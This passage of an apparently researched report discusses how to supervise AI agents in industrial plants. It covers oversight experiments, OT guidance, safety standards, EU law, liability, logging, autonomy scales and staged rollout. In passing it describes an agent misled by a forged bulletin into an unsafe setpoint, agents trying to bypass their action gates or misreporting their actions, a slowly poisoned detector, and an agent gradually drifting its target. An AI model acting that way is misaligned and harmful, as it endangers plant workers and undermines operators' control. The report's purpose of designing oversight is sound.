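Supporters of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from poor design. Better displays, fewer and more consequential approvals, and regular practice should all help, but the evidence for them is uneven.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant test of displays. Its results come from 87 of the 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, recruited to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each person dealt with two simpler faults and with an overheating reactor that set off a flood of alarms. One group had basic displays, a second had alarm prioritisation, a third had on-screen procedures as well, and a fourth also had an AI system that identified the fault and recommended steps.

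Prioritising alarms significantly reduced errors during the flood but made little difference to the simpler faults. The AI system helped people react to and recover from the simpler faults faster, but during the flood its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

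There is weaker evidence that explaining the AI's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. In the manoeuvre experiment, people with a display meant to make the adviser more transparent followed its wrong advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for people without it. The difference was not statistically significant (*d* = −0.29, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster (effect size 0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A plant should therefore test whether a new display helps operators catch bad actions, since the operators' opinion of it could be misleading.

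One reason to require fewer approvals is that reviewers become less careful when they have too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth is likely to approve whatever comes next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several alternatives to constant approval, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and marking irreversible actions.

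Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error.

Simply reducing the number of approval requests can weaken supervision. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for whether the system should allow, ask about or never permit actions such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's unwanted activity than people who were asked to approve every action.

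The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Eighteen requests may also be too few to cause much fatigue. At the tank, a rule that blocks inflows above 0.05 would protect more reliably than one that requires the operator's approval each time.

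Some experimental evidence suggests that practice with feedback helps programmers fix hidden defects. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed, then gave them three more tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while their confidence barely changed. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks.

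The benefit of a warning may fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one dramatic drill a year won't keep operators alert.

Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't possible. Operators may welcome manual control. At one automated plant she knew of, they switched to it at night unless managers were present. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a basic simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should also cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

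Bad requests meant to keep operators alert are better inserted in a simulator than among the agent's real requests. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In the simulator, the plant can record how many bad requests each shift catches and how long it takes.

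## What guidance, standards and law require

No single law sets out how a plant must control an AI agent. Owners have to combine non-binding government advice with technical standards, supplier contracts and laws that mostly predate these agents. Standards are voluntary unless a regulator, insurer or customer requires them.

### Government guidance

The most relevant advice is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). Its firmest warning is about language models, which CISA and its partners believe "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They add that the models can make up plausible but false information. By safety they mean protection from physical harm. Deciding whether to close the tank's inlet at 4.5 m is clearly a safety decision. Choosing an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres per second to save energy looks like ordinary control, but a bad choice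 can still fill the tank.

The agencies' advice on control in general is less absolute. Plants should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies recommend having a person step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a threshold. They also recommend the fallback to non-AI control described earlier. Before adopting AI, the owner should ask whether an established technology would do the job.

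The agencies want plants to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with the time of each. The AI should appear in the log under its own identity, distinct from those of people and other machines.

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that the buyer may not know about and that may need an internet connection to work. The guidance therefore recommends contracts that make vendors disclose AI features, list the software components and state where the models run. A vendor should also warn customers if it finds that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The owner should decide when AI features are on or off, and whether the vendor may train models on plant data.

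In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand) went further, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. All six agencies had also signed the December guidance. The two documents differ partly because the May one is mainly about language-model agents in office computing. A plant that followed both documents would let such an agent read the tank's records and propose an inflow, but probably not change the setpoint by itself.

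The UK's interim advice of August 2026 gives organisations more discretion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants them to assess how much autonomy a job needs, then match the controls to the risk. For higher-risk work, the centre calls for human oversight, live monitoring and a named person responsible for the agent. It is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

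All of this is voluntary. The December guidance is still in its initial version, and later US documents add to it without replacing it. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes one of these later documents, from October 2026, which is intended mainly for defence and national security systems. "Zero trust" means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and continually verifying every user, device and connection.

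The ten practices for handling agent incidents, also from October, may apply to companies that use agents as well as to developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines both incidents and near misses, where a near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. A failed attempt by the tank's agent to bypass its gate would probably count as a near miss, and the plant would have good reason to investigate it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain an agent.

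Although the October practices are voluntary, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they do, a plant owner who chose not to follow them might have to explain that choice in court after an accident.

### Standards for networks and safety functions

IEC 62443 is the main family of international standards for OT security. They call for engineers to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to control every connection, or conduit, between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

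At the tank, the agent could be in one zone, the PLC and the action gate in a second, and the SIS in a third. The conduit from the agent to the gate would carry only inflow requests. Zones do little to stop a bad request, because a forged bulletin and the command it leads to both travel through permitted conduits.

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers start from the hazard, decide how much risk reduction a safety function must provide, and have to show that the equipment achieves it. The required reliability is called a safety integrity level (SIL).

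| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The tank's trip is assumed to fail one time in a hundred, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The standards also cover the people and procedures around the equipment, including tests, bypasses and later changes. IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, so an owner who gives an agent read access to the trip's status should revisit that assessment.

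The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, human factors and security, but most of the detail on these subjects will be in other documents.

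A draft on the website of the British standards body BSI shows how this would work for AI. It sorts AI software into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified methods that would give enough assurance for class III. The draft covers class I by itself, covers class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover class III. A large language model would probably belong in class III today, so the draft is consistent with the government warning about safety decisions.

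### Standards for AI that are still unfinished

The missing specification has been slow to arrive. Its first part, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, will set requirements for three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that decides when to trip the tank
- conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as the tank's existing trip
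- AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions.

The middle case is the most useful for plants with agents because nobody has to prove that the agent is safe. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the specification comes out, engineers can use ISO/IEC (2024), an earlier technical report with the same title that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

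NIST's work on agent security is also incomplete. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is writing "overlays" that adapt those controls to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for teams of agents, but by October 2026 the project had released a detailed outline only for predictive AI.

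NIST has made more progress on agent identity, publishing ten design principles on 27 October, which are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Like the UK centre, NIST recommends separate identities and short-lived access for agents. It also recommends that each agent be traceable to whoever launched it, and that its actions be recorded in a form it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

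### When industrial AI is high-risk under EU law

Most of the obligations in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment, and that needs an assessment by an outside body.

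Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Software that closes a water tank's inlet to prevent an overflow would clearly qualify. An agent that adjusts the same inlet to save energy is a harder case, because its purpose isn't to protect people, even though its mistakes could hurt them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers narrowed the definition this year, which makes such an agent less likely to qualify.

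Whether an agent counts as high-risk also depends on the type of plant. Chemical production isn't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so an agent at a chemical tank could fall outside the high-risk category unless a product law places it there. The owner would still have duties under other laws, including those on worker safety and major accidents.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override it. The article also names automation bias. It requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A button that removed the tank's agent but left the inflow at 0.06 would be very unlikely to meet this requirement.

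Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must make the system resilient to faults, which they may do through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. That wording plausibly covers prompt injection, although the article doesn't name it.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

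| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The Council of the EU confirms both AI Act dates. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, adds that the amendment clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. The Act generally doesn't apply to these older systems unless their design changes significantly. Vendors may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, so an older agent could come under the Act if a new model counts as a significant design change.

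### The Machinery Regulation

The amendment moved machinery, such as robots and conveyors, out of the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine.

The requirements themselves remain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the European Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that is due to apply by 2 August 2028.

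The regulation already has relevant rules that don't depend on this step. Control systems have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A safety component that changes its behaviour through machine learning needs an outside assessment. For the conveyor that an agent tried to restart while someone was clearing a jam, the manufacturer would have to consider a forged restart command as well as an accidental one.

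A note from the Northern Ireland Assembly on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect and the old Machinery Directive ends. Industry groups had asked for more time on the regulation's cybersecurity provisions. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint letter published by CEMA, Europe's farm-machinery association, argues that these provisions are a much bigger change than earlier revisions.

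### Binding rules for the US power grid

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for industrial plants, but some sectors have binding cybersecurity rules. For the high-voltage power grid, the reliability organisation NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the energy regulator FERC approves them. Companies that violate these standards can face large fines.

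The CIP standards cover a computer based on what it can do to the grid, whether or not it runs AI. The main test is whether its failure or misuse could harm grid operations within 15 minutes. An agent that can open circuit breakers or change a large generator's output would usually qualify, while one that drafts next month's maintenance plan probably wouldn't. The storage tank's agent would qualify if the same test applied to the tank, since it can bring the tank to its trip level in twelve and a half minutes.

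The obligations increase with the importance of the site. At more important sites, companies must keep covered computers behind a controlled network boundary and block all traffic that has no documented reason to cross it. They must also authorise and record software changes, which would probably include a new version of an agent's model. These rules are hard to follow when the agent's model runs in a vendor's cloud and the vendor decides when to change it.

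The grid example shows that existing rules can restrict an agent considerably without mentioning AI. But they focus on access and changes, so an agent with authorised access could still choose a bad setpoint.

### Who is responsible for one bad command

Suppose an instruction in a forged bulletin leads the tank's agent to request an inflow of 0.06, and the gate accepts it. The operator misses the alarm. A technician left the trip bypassed after a test, so the tank overflows after 1,000 seconds and injures a worker.

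| Party | Its part in the accident | What it might say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model obeyed text in a document | It had published test results showing that this sometimes happens |
| Agent vendor | Its software let a model that reads outside text request setpoints | It had told customers to install a strict gate |
| Integrator | It built a gate that checked only the range of the inflow | The owner had approved that specification |
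| Plant owner | Its staff left the trip bypassed and missed the alarm | The vendor had sold the agent as suitable for this task |

Each defence has some merit, so the parties should settle their roles before installation. CISA and its partners advise owners to define these roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, and state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The owner will usually answer to regulators first, because it runs the site and employs the people there. A contract can make a supplier pay for an accident, but it generally can't transfer the legal duties the owner owes its workers.

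If the agent were high-risk under the AI Act, the vendor would normally be the "provider", responsible for the design, and the plant owner the "deployer". A deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. An owner that buys a general-purpose agent and gives it a high-risk job can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The model developer has a separate duty to supply documentation to companies that build products on its model.

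Under a new EU directive on product liability, the injured worker may also be able to seek compensation from the maker of a defective agent or of a defective component in it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The owner couldn't use it to recover the cost of a tank used only for business, so recovering that loss would depend on the contracts.

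The National Law Review article recommends checking those contracts for terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. For the tank, the contract should require the vendor to report a known weakness within a fixed time and hand over its logs after an accident. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, because the plant's tests apply only to the version tested.

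### Records an investigator would need

An ordinary control-system log would show only a normal request from a recognised agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such legitimate-looking records can delay detection. An investigator would need much more than this log to divide responsibility among the four parties.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every text and reading the agent received, with its source | Whether a forgery or false reading led to the request |
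| Versions of the model, standing instructions, tools and gate rules | Whether a supplier or the plant had changed something |
| All the agent's requests, including refused ones | Whether the agent had tried something similar before |
| The gate's inputs and decisions | Why the gate let the request through |
| Who gave or approved an instruction, and what their screen showed | Whether a person could have recognised the danger |
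| Setpoints, readings, alarms and operators' actions | What happened in the plant, and when |
| Tests and bypasses of the trip | Why the last protection failed |

The clocks that timestamp these records have to be synchronized. The operator had 250 seconds before the alarm and 750 seconds between the alarm and the overflow, so if the gate's clock and the alarm system's clock differed by a few minutes, a prompt response could look late.

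If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor also holds the record of the agent's steps, as an executive of the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar. The systems that receive the agent's requests keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write. The plant should therefore record every request at the gate, even if the vendor promises full access to its records.

CISA recommended in November 2026 that organisations send security and operational logs to a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An intruder who takes over the tank's control system then can't use that access to erase the logs.

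Legal minimums for keeping records vary widely. The CIP standards require many security logs to be kept for 90 days, and the AI Act requires at least six months for the logs of high-risk systems. The Machinery Regulation requires one year for data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and five years for records of safety software versions.

Keeping logs for ninety days can easily be too little. The Mitiga executive notes that OpenAI notified Australia of an agent's breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Even six months of logs wouldn't cover the gradual poisoning of the tank's detector, which took eleven monthly retrainings. A gate that logs one decision every five minutes produces only about 105,000 entries a year, so a plant can keep them for several years. Copies of everything a language model reads take more space and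 may contain personal data, which the plant might have to delete sooner.

Investigators should also check the agent's explanation against the plant's records. The October practices recommend that people verify the key facts, and that any AI used for cross-checking come from a different model family.

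## How much supervision different tasks need

Laws and official guidance call for plant owners to supervise AI agents but mostly don't specify how closely to supervise each task. The storage tank's agent might draft a maintenance order, change the inflow or ask to restart a pump, and a mistake in some of these tasks could do far more harm than in others. Owners should therefore grant autonomy for particular actions in particular plant states, rather than to the agent as a whole. For example, the agent might be allowed to raise the inflow slightly while the outlet pump is running, but not while someone is repairing the pump.

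### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides how much supervision an AI system needs. Reviewers rate what the system can do on one five-level scale and what it may do on another. The capability rating sets the maximum permission, and the reviewers then consider risk, reversibility and accountability. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest permission level, the developers have to redesign the system. Companies already treat staff this way. For example, a new operator may know how to restart a compressor but still have to ask the supervisor first.

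One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves the important repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. ExxonMobil lets the system act at all because staff can check its results against the original data and undo a repair.

The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out tasks but is only allowed to give advice. Engineers have no independent reference for checking its conclusions, and they can't correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

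Zheng and colleagues treat control commands for a chemical process as irreversible, unlike a coding agent's version-controlled changes. This is a sensible default but too broad for the tank, where an operator can reverse a small increase in inflow within minutes, but not a spill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, is more specific and sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action in each phase of the work.

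### Five criteria

Engineers should base the level of supervision for a task mainly on the worst that could happen if the agent gave a wrong command and both the gate and the operator missed it.

Whether a command can be reversed depends on its effect as well as the command itself. An operator can restore a setpoint in a second, but the tank may already hold several cubic metres too much.

The time available to intervene is the time between a command and the harm it could cause. Whether waiting is safe also matters. An hour's delay in answering a request to start a conveyor loses production, but the same delay in answering a request to cut the inflow to a tank may let the tank overflow.

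The plant also needs a way to check the agent's inputs without relying on the agent or on the sensor being checked. At the tank, for example, the flow meters can show that the level reading is frozen.

Finally, the fallback has to work from whatever state the agent leaves the process in. For example, conventional level control is a strong fallback at 3.0 m but a weak one at 4.4 m.

As with the ADMIT gates, a good result on one criterion shouldn't make up for a bad one on another.

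### Four tasks

In the table, the tank starts at 3.0 m with an outflow of 0.04 cubic metres per second, and the agent may set the inflow between 0.035 and 0.045.

| Criterion | Draft a maintenance order | Change the inflow within narrow limits | Restart a conveyor near people | Bypass the tank's trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence | A technician does the wrong job | The tank fills to its trip | Death or serious injury | The tank overflows |
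| Reversibility | Easy until someone issues the order | Easy for about 50 minutes | None after an injury | Easy until the trip is needed |
| Time available | Hours or days | 33 minutes between alarm and trip | A fraction of a second | Very little once the tank is overfilling |
| Independent check | A planner can inspect the pump | Flow meters and a second level sensor | Someone who can see the whole machine | A second engineer can review the reason |
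| Fallback | The planner writes the order | Level control, then the trip | Leave the conveyor stopped | None, because the trip is the last layer |
| Supervision | The agent drafts and a person issues | Human monitoring, with an action gate | Human approval at the machine, with an interlock | The agent has no permission |

The agent can draft maintenance orders freely because a draft does nothing until someone issues it. The person who issues it still has to read it properly. The exception is orders that affect the trip, which a person should initiate.

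The limits on the inflow provide most of the protection. At an inflow of 0.045, the level rises by 0.0005 m per second and takes 50 minutes to reach the trip. The operator has 33 of those minutes to respond after the alarm, slightly more than the common 30-minute rule of thumb. However, if the outlet pump stopped, the tank would reach the trip in five and a half minutes, so the permission should require an automatic response to a pump failure. It should also lapse if the level reading disagrees with the flow meters or an operator takes manual control.

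Restarting a stopped conveyor is a good case for requiring approval because leaving it stopped is safe. Approval from the control room isn't enough if the operator can't see whether someone is reaching into the machine. The controller also needs to check the line's state at the moment of the restart. An agent could have more freedom to start a standby pump in a fenced area with nobody inside, even though the command might look almost the same.

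Bypassing the trip removes the protection that makes the other permissions acceptable. A plant sometimes has to bypass it for testing, but people should make that decision under the plant's bypass procedure. The agent could help by reminding them that the bypass is still in place.

### How authority narrows when evidence gets worse

ADMITBench, the framework behind the ADMIT checks, makes permission depend on one of three authority levels. Misra and colleagues define them as follows:

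- **A0, advisory:** The agent may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest asking a person. It can't issue a command to the plant.
- **A1, supervised:** The agent may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, once the procedure's conditions are met.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** The agent may propose actions from a fixed list within an operating envelope, and the safety gates still apply.

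An agent's authority can narrow during an incident if evidence becomes unreliable, conditions are abnormal or site policy requires it, but it can't widen just because the model generates a justification for broader action. One test case checks this on a distillation column where the agent lacks the authority to act. The agent has to refer the decision to a person, and it fails if it issues a command, even a technically useful one.

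At the tank, the agent might have A2 authority in normal operation. If the level reading differed from the flow balance by 0.05 m, the agent would drop to A1 for increases in inflow. If the reading disappeared, the agent would drop to A0, and conventional software would match the inflow to the outflow. The plant could also narrow the permitted range or add an approval step without removing the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this approach but does not test it experimentally.

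The rule for narrowing authority needs care. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that combines trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R* into a score:

$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R$$

If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent's authority drops immediately to the level that the new score supports. To gain a level, the agent needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the next threshold. The comparison policy waits for three scores before either raising or lowering authority.

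Each simulation had a 20-step period of poor conditions. The table shows the average number of those steps in which the agent kept more authority than its score supported.

| How conditions worsened | Immediate cuts after a sharp drop | Three scores needed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

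The policy worked very well after a sudden decline and badly after a gradual one. When the decline took 10 or 20 steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger a cut, so the agent never lost any authority. A level sensor at the tank could also drift too slowly to trigger a cut. The obvious remedy is to add a fixed limit, such as withdrawing authority whenever two level sensors differ by 0.1 m, however slowly the gap grew. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of trigger but haven't tested this. Their experiments used artificial signals, with no agent or plant.

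### Published autonomy scales

Engineers have published several scales of plant autonomy, many of them modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. The same level number can describe different degrees of autonomy on different scales.

ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, puts an ordinary control loop at level 2. The automation company ABB has published two different scales. Gamer and Isaksson's *Autonomous systems* allows extensive low-level automation at level 0, whereas Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems* puts control loops at level 1. The scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* starts with plants that use no AI, so a conventional loop would be at level 0, however sophisticated.

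The process-industry associations WIB and NAMUR rate a plant's autonomy by how many of its process units are autonomous and to what degree. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, explains that selected units are semi-autonomous at level 3 and autonomous between planned shutdowns at level 4. At level 5, every unit is autonomous between planned shutdowns.

| Scale | Levels | Ordinary control loop | Highest level |
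|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Advisory Group | 0–5 | 2 | People may not need to intervene |
| Gamer and Isaksson | 0–5 | 0 | The system handles all situations, and people may be absent |
| Wiese | 0–5 | 1 | The system handles all situations |
| Litjens and colleagues | 0–5 | 2 in their example | All units run autonomously between planned shutdowns |
| NRC | 0–4 | 0 | AI runs the plant without human oversight |
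| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A5 | Not rated | The agent acts alone under policies that people set |
| Misra and colleagues | A0–A2 | Not rated | The agent proposes actions within fixed limits |

A vendor's claim of "level 3 autonomy" therefore means little unless the vendor names the scale. Even "A1" is ambiguous, because it is ExxonMobil's lowest permission but the middle level in ADMITBench.

The scales still contain useful distinctions. Gamer and Isaksson place the important break between levels 2 and 3, where the person goes from actively controlling the process to having at most a passive role. The NRC expects that higher autonomy may need more regulatory scrutiny, and it also asks whether AI could affect the plant's safety, security or control. A very capable agent can matter little on that last test if it only reads documents.

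A single autonomy level for a whole plant hides important differences between its tasks and units. Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2020), in *The autonomous industrial plant*, note that control-room work, field work, maintenance and production planning may each need their own levels. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a plant whose neighbouring units run at levels 0, 3 and 5.

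The scales also describe progress, which can suggest that a higher number is better. In the WIB and NAMUR example, a chemical company first adds predictive control, then automates startup and shutdown, and finally adds fallback strategies to keep production going after an instrument fails, until a planned shutdown. But a plant that uses an AI agent should have a safe response to a failed instrument before the agent controls anything.

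### Human approval for all active control

People can notice things that aren't in the control system, which is a good reason to make them approve every change. Borghesan and colleagues point out that operators still tour plants to look for problems visible from outside the equipment. During an upset, operators may also need evidence beyond the control-room signals. An operator who has just seen a contractor on the tank's roof can refuse a change that passes every rule in the gate. Requiring approval also means that a wrong proposal takes effect only if a person mistakenly approves it.

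The main objection is that people can't give this much attention to every request. In the experiments on supervision, people caught between about 14 and 60 per cent of bad actions. An agent that reviews the tank every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If every decision needed approval, an operator with 20 such tanks would get a request every 15 seconds on average. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, also lists poor handovers between teams as something that can weaken an approval process.

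Requiring approval for everything could therefore make approval of the conveyor restart less reliable. It is better to save approval for rare actions where a person can add information and waiting is safe.

### Bounded autonomy behind fixed gates

A gate applies the same rule to every request, no matter how many it has handled or how persuasive the text is, so people can concentrate on unusual cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes this arrangement for software security. The machine may take reversible actions with limited consequences, while a person can stop it at any time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards.

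But a gate protects only against dangers that engineers have described correctly. Borghesan and colleagues observed in 2022 that widely used process simulators were very limited in how well they could reproduce abnormal operation. They also considered fixed rules too rigid to cover the many possible upsets. Plants wear out and get modified, so a rule that was right at installation may become wrong.

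This objection is much stronger for a refinery than for the inflow of one tank. For the tank, engineers can work out the worst command between 0.035 and 0.045 and check what would happen if the agent issued it at a bad moment. They can't do this for every combination of commands across a hundred connected units. The case for bounded autonomy is therefore most convincing when the bounds are narrow enough for engineers to analyse everything the agent could do within them.

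### Wider autonomy when people are too slow or in danger

Some faults develop faster than anyone can respond. Borghesan and colleagues argue that software is faster and more consistent than a person where a suitable method exists. They also attribute most plant upsets to human error, which they say usually results from poor organisation or design.

In other places, the work endangers people. ABB Review's *Autonomous systems* reports two field tests of a robot that places explosives in drilled holes in a Swedish underground mine. Requiring a person to supervise from nearby would defeat much of the robot's purpose. At remote sites, a broken communications link can end human supervision entirely, and the local system then has to keep control or shut down safely.

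Simple plants can already run unattended. Borghesan and colleagues cite a Shell plant and several undersea processing plants in the North Sea. These examples predate today's language-model agents, so they are better evidence for conventional automation than for giving such an agent wide authority.

Wider autonomy also tends to fail when help is most needed. Borghesan and colleagues note that operators still handle most abnormal events. Like Bainbridge, they raise the problem that automation leaves operators less prepared for those events, and they suggest this problem could limit how far a plant can increase autonomy in small steps.

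A task that requires a fast response or takes place somewhere dangerous doesn't necessarily need an AI agent. A fixed trip can close the tank's inlet faster than a language model can process the alarm. In dangerous workplaces, a remote control room can keep operators safe and still in charge, and ABB has also built a remote station for the mining robot. The case for wider autonomy is strongest where neither option works, such as at an unmanned site with an unreliable link and a process too varied for fixed rules.

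### Introducing an agent in stages

A plant can start with observation, in which the agent records the inflow it would choose but nobody acts on it. Engineers run its choices through the gate and compare them with the operators'. This is safe, but the tank responds only to the operators' decisions, so the agent never deals with the results of its own. The agent on the simulated distillation column, which gradually lowered its purity target, might have looked reasonable at each step. Engineers therefore also need to let the agent run a simulated tank for long periods.

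During the advice stage, operators see the agent's proposals and decide whether to enter them. The plant should count a harmful proposal as a failure even if an operator rejects it. Otherwise the agent would look safer than it is because operators caught its mistakes.

The agent can then begin limited action. The plant should write down the criteria for moving in either direction before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the tank, they might look like this:

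| Stage | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent makes no harmful choice in an agreed number of decisions and responds safely to simulated pump failures and frozen readings | A serious error requires redesign |
| Advice | Harmful proposals stay below the agreed limit, and every shift has practised taking over | The agent makes a harmful proposal that nobody can explain |
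| Limited action | A new trial supports a wider range or another action | The agent tries to bypass the gate, misreports its actions or causes an unexplained disturbance |

An agent should return to observation when its model is replaced with a new version, because the earlier results came from different software. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar system for coding agents, in which an agent needs specified evidence for each level of autonomy. It automatically loses a level if repeated tests or live results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

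Zheng and colleagues also let an organisation return a system to an advisory role if operating conditions change. A shift supervisor should be able to make this change routinely, without proving that the agent is at fault. Tasks can move separately, so an agent that chooses inflows well doesn't automatically get permission to restart machinery.

### What a trial without failures proves

Suppose the agent makes 30,000 decisions without a failure. Engineers have defined a failure in advance as any request that would bring the tank to its trip within an hour. If the decisions are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30,000 times. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

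$$(1-p)^{30{,}000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than one in 10,000, a trial this long would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that.

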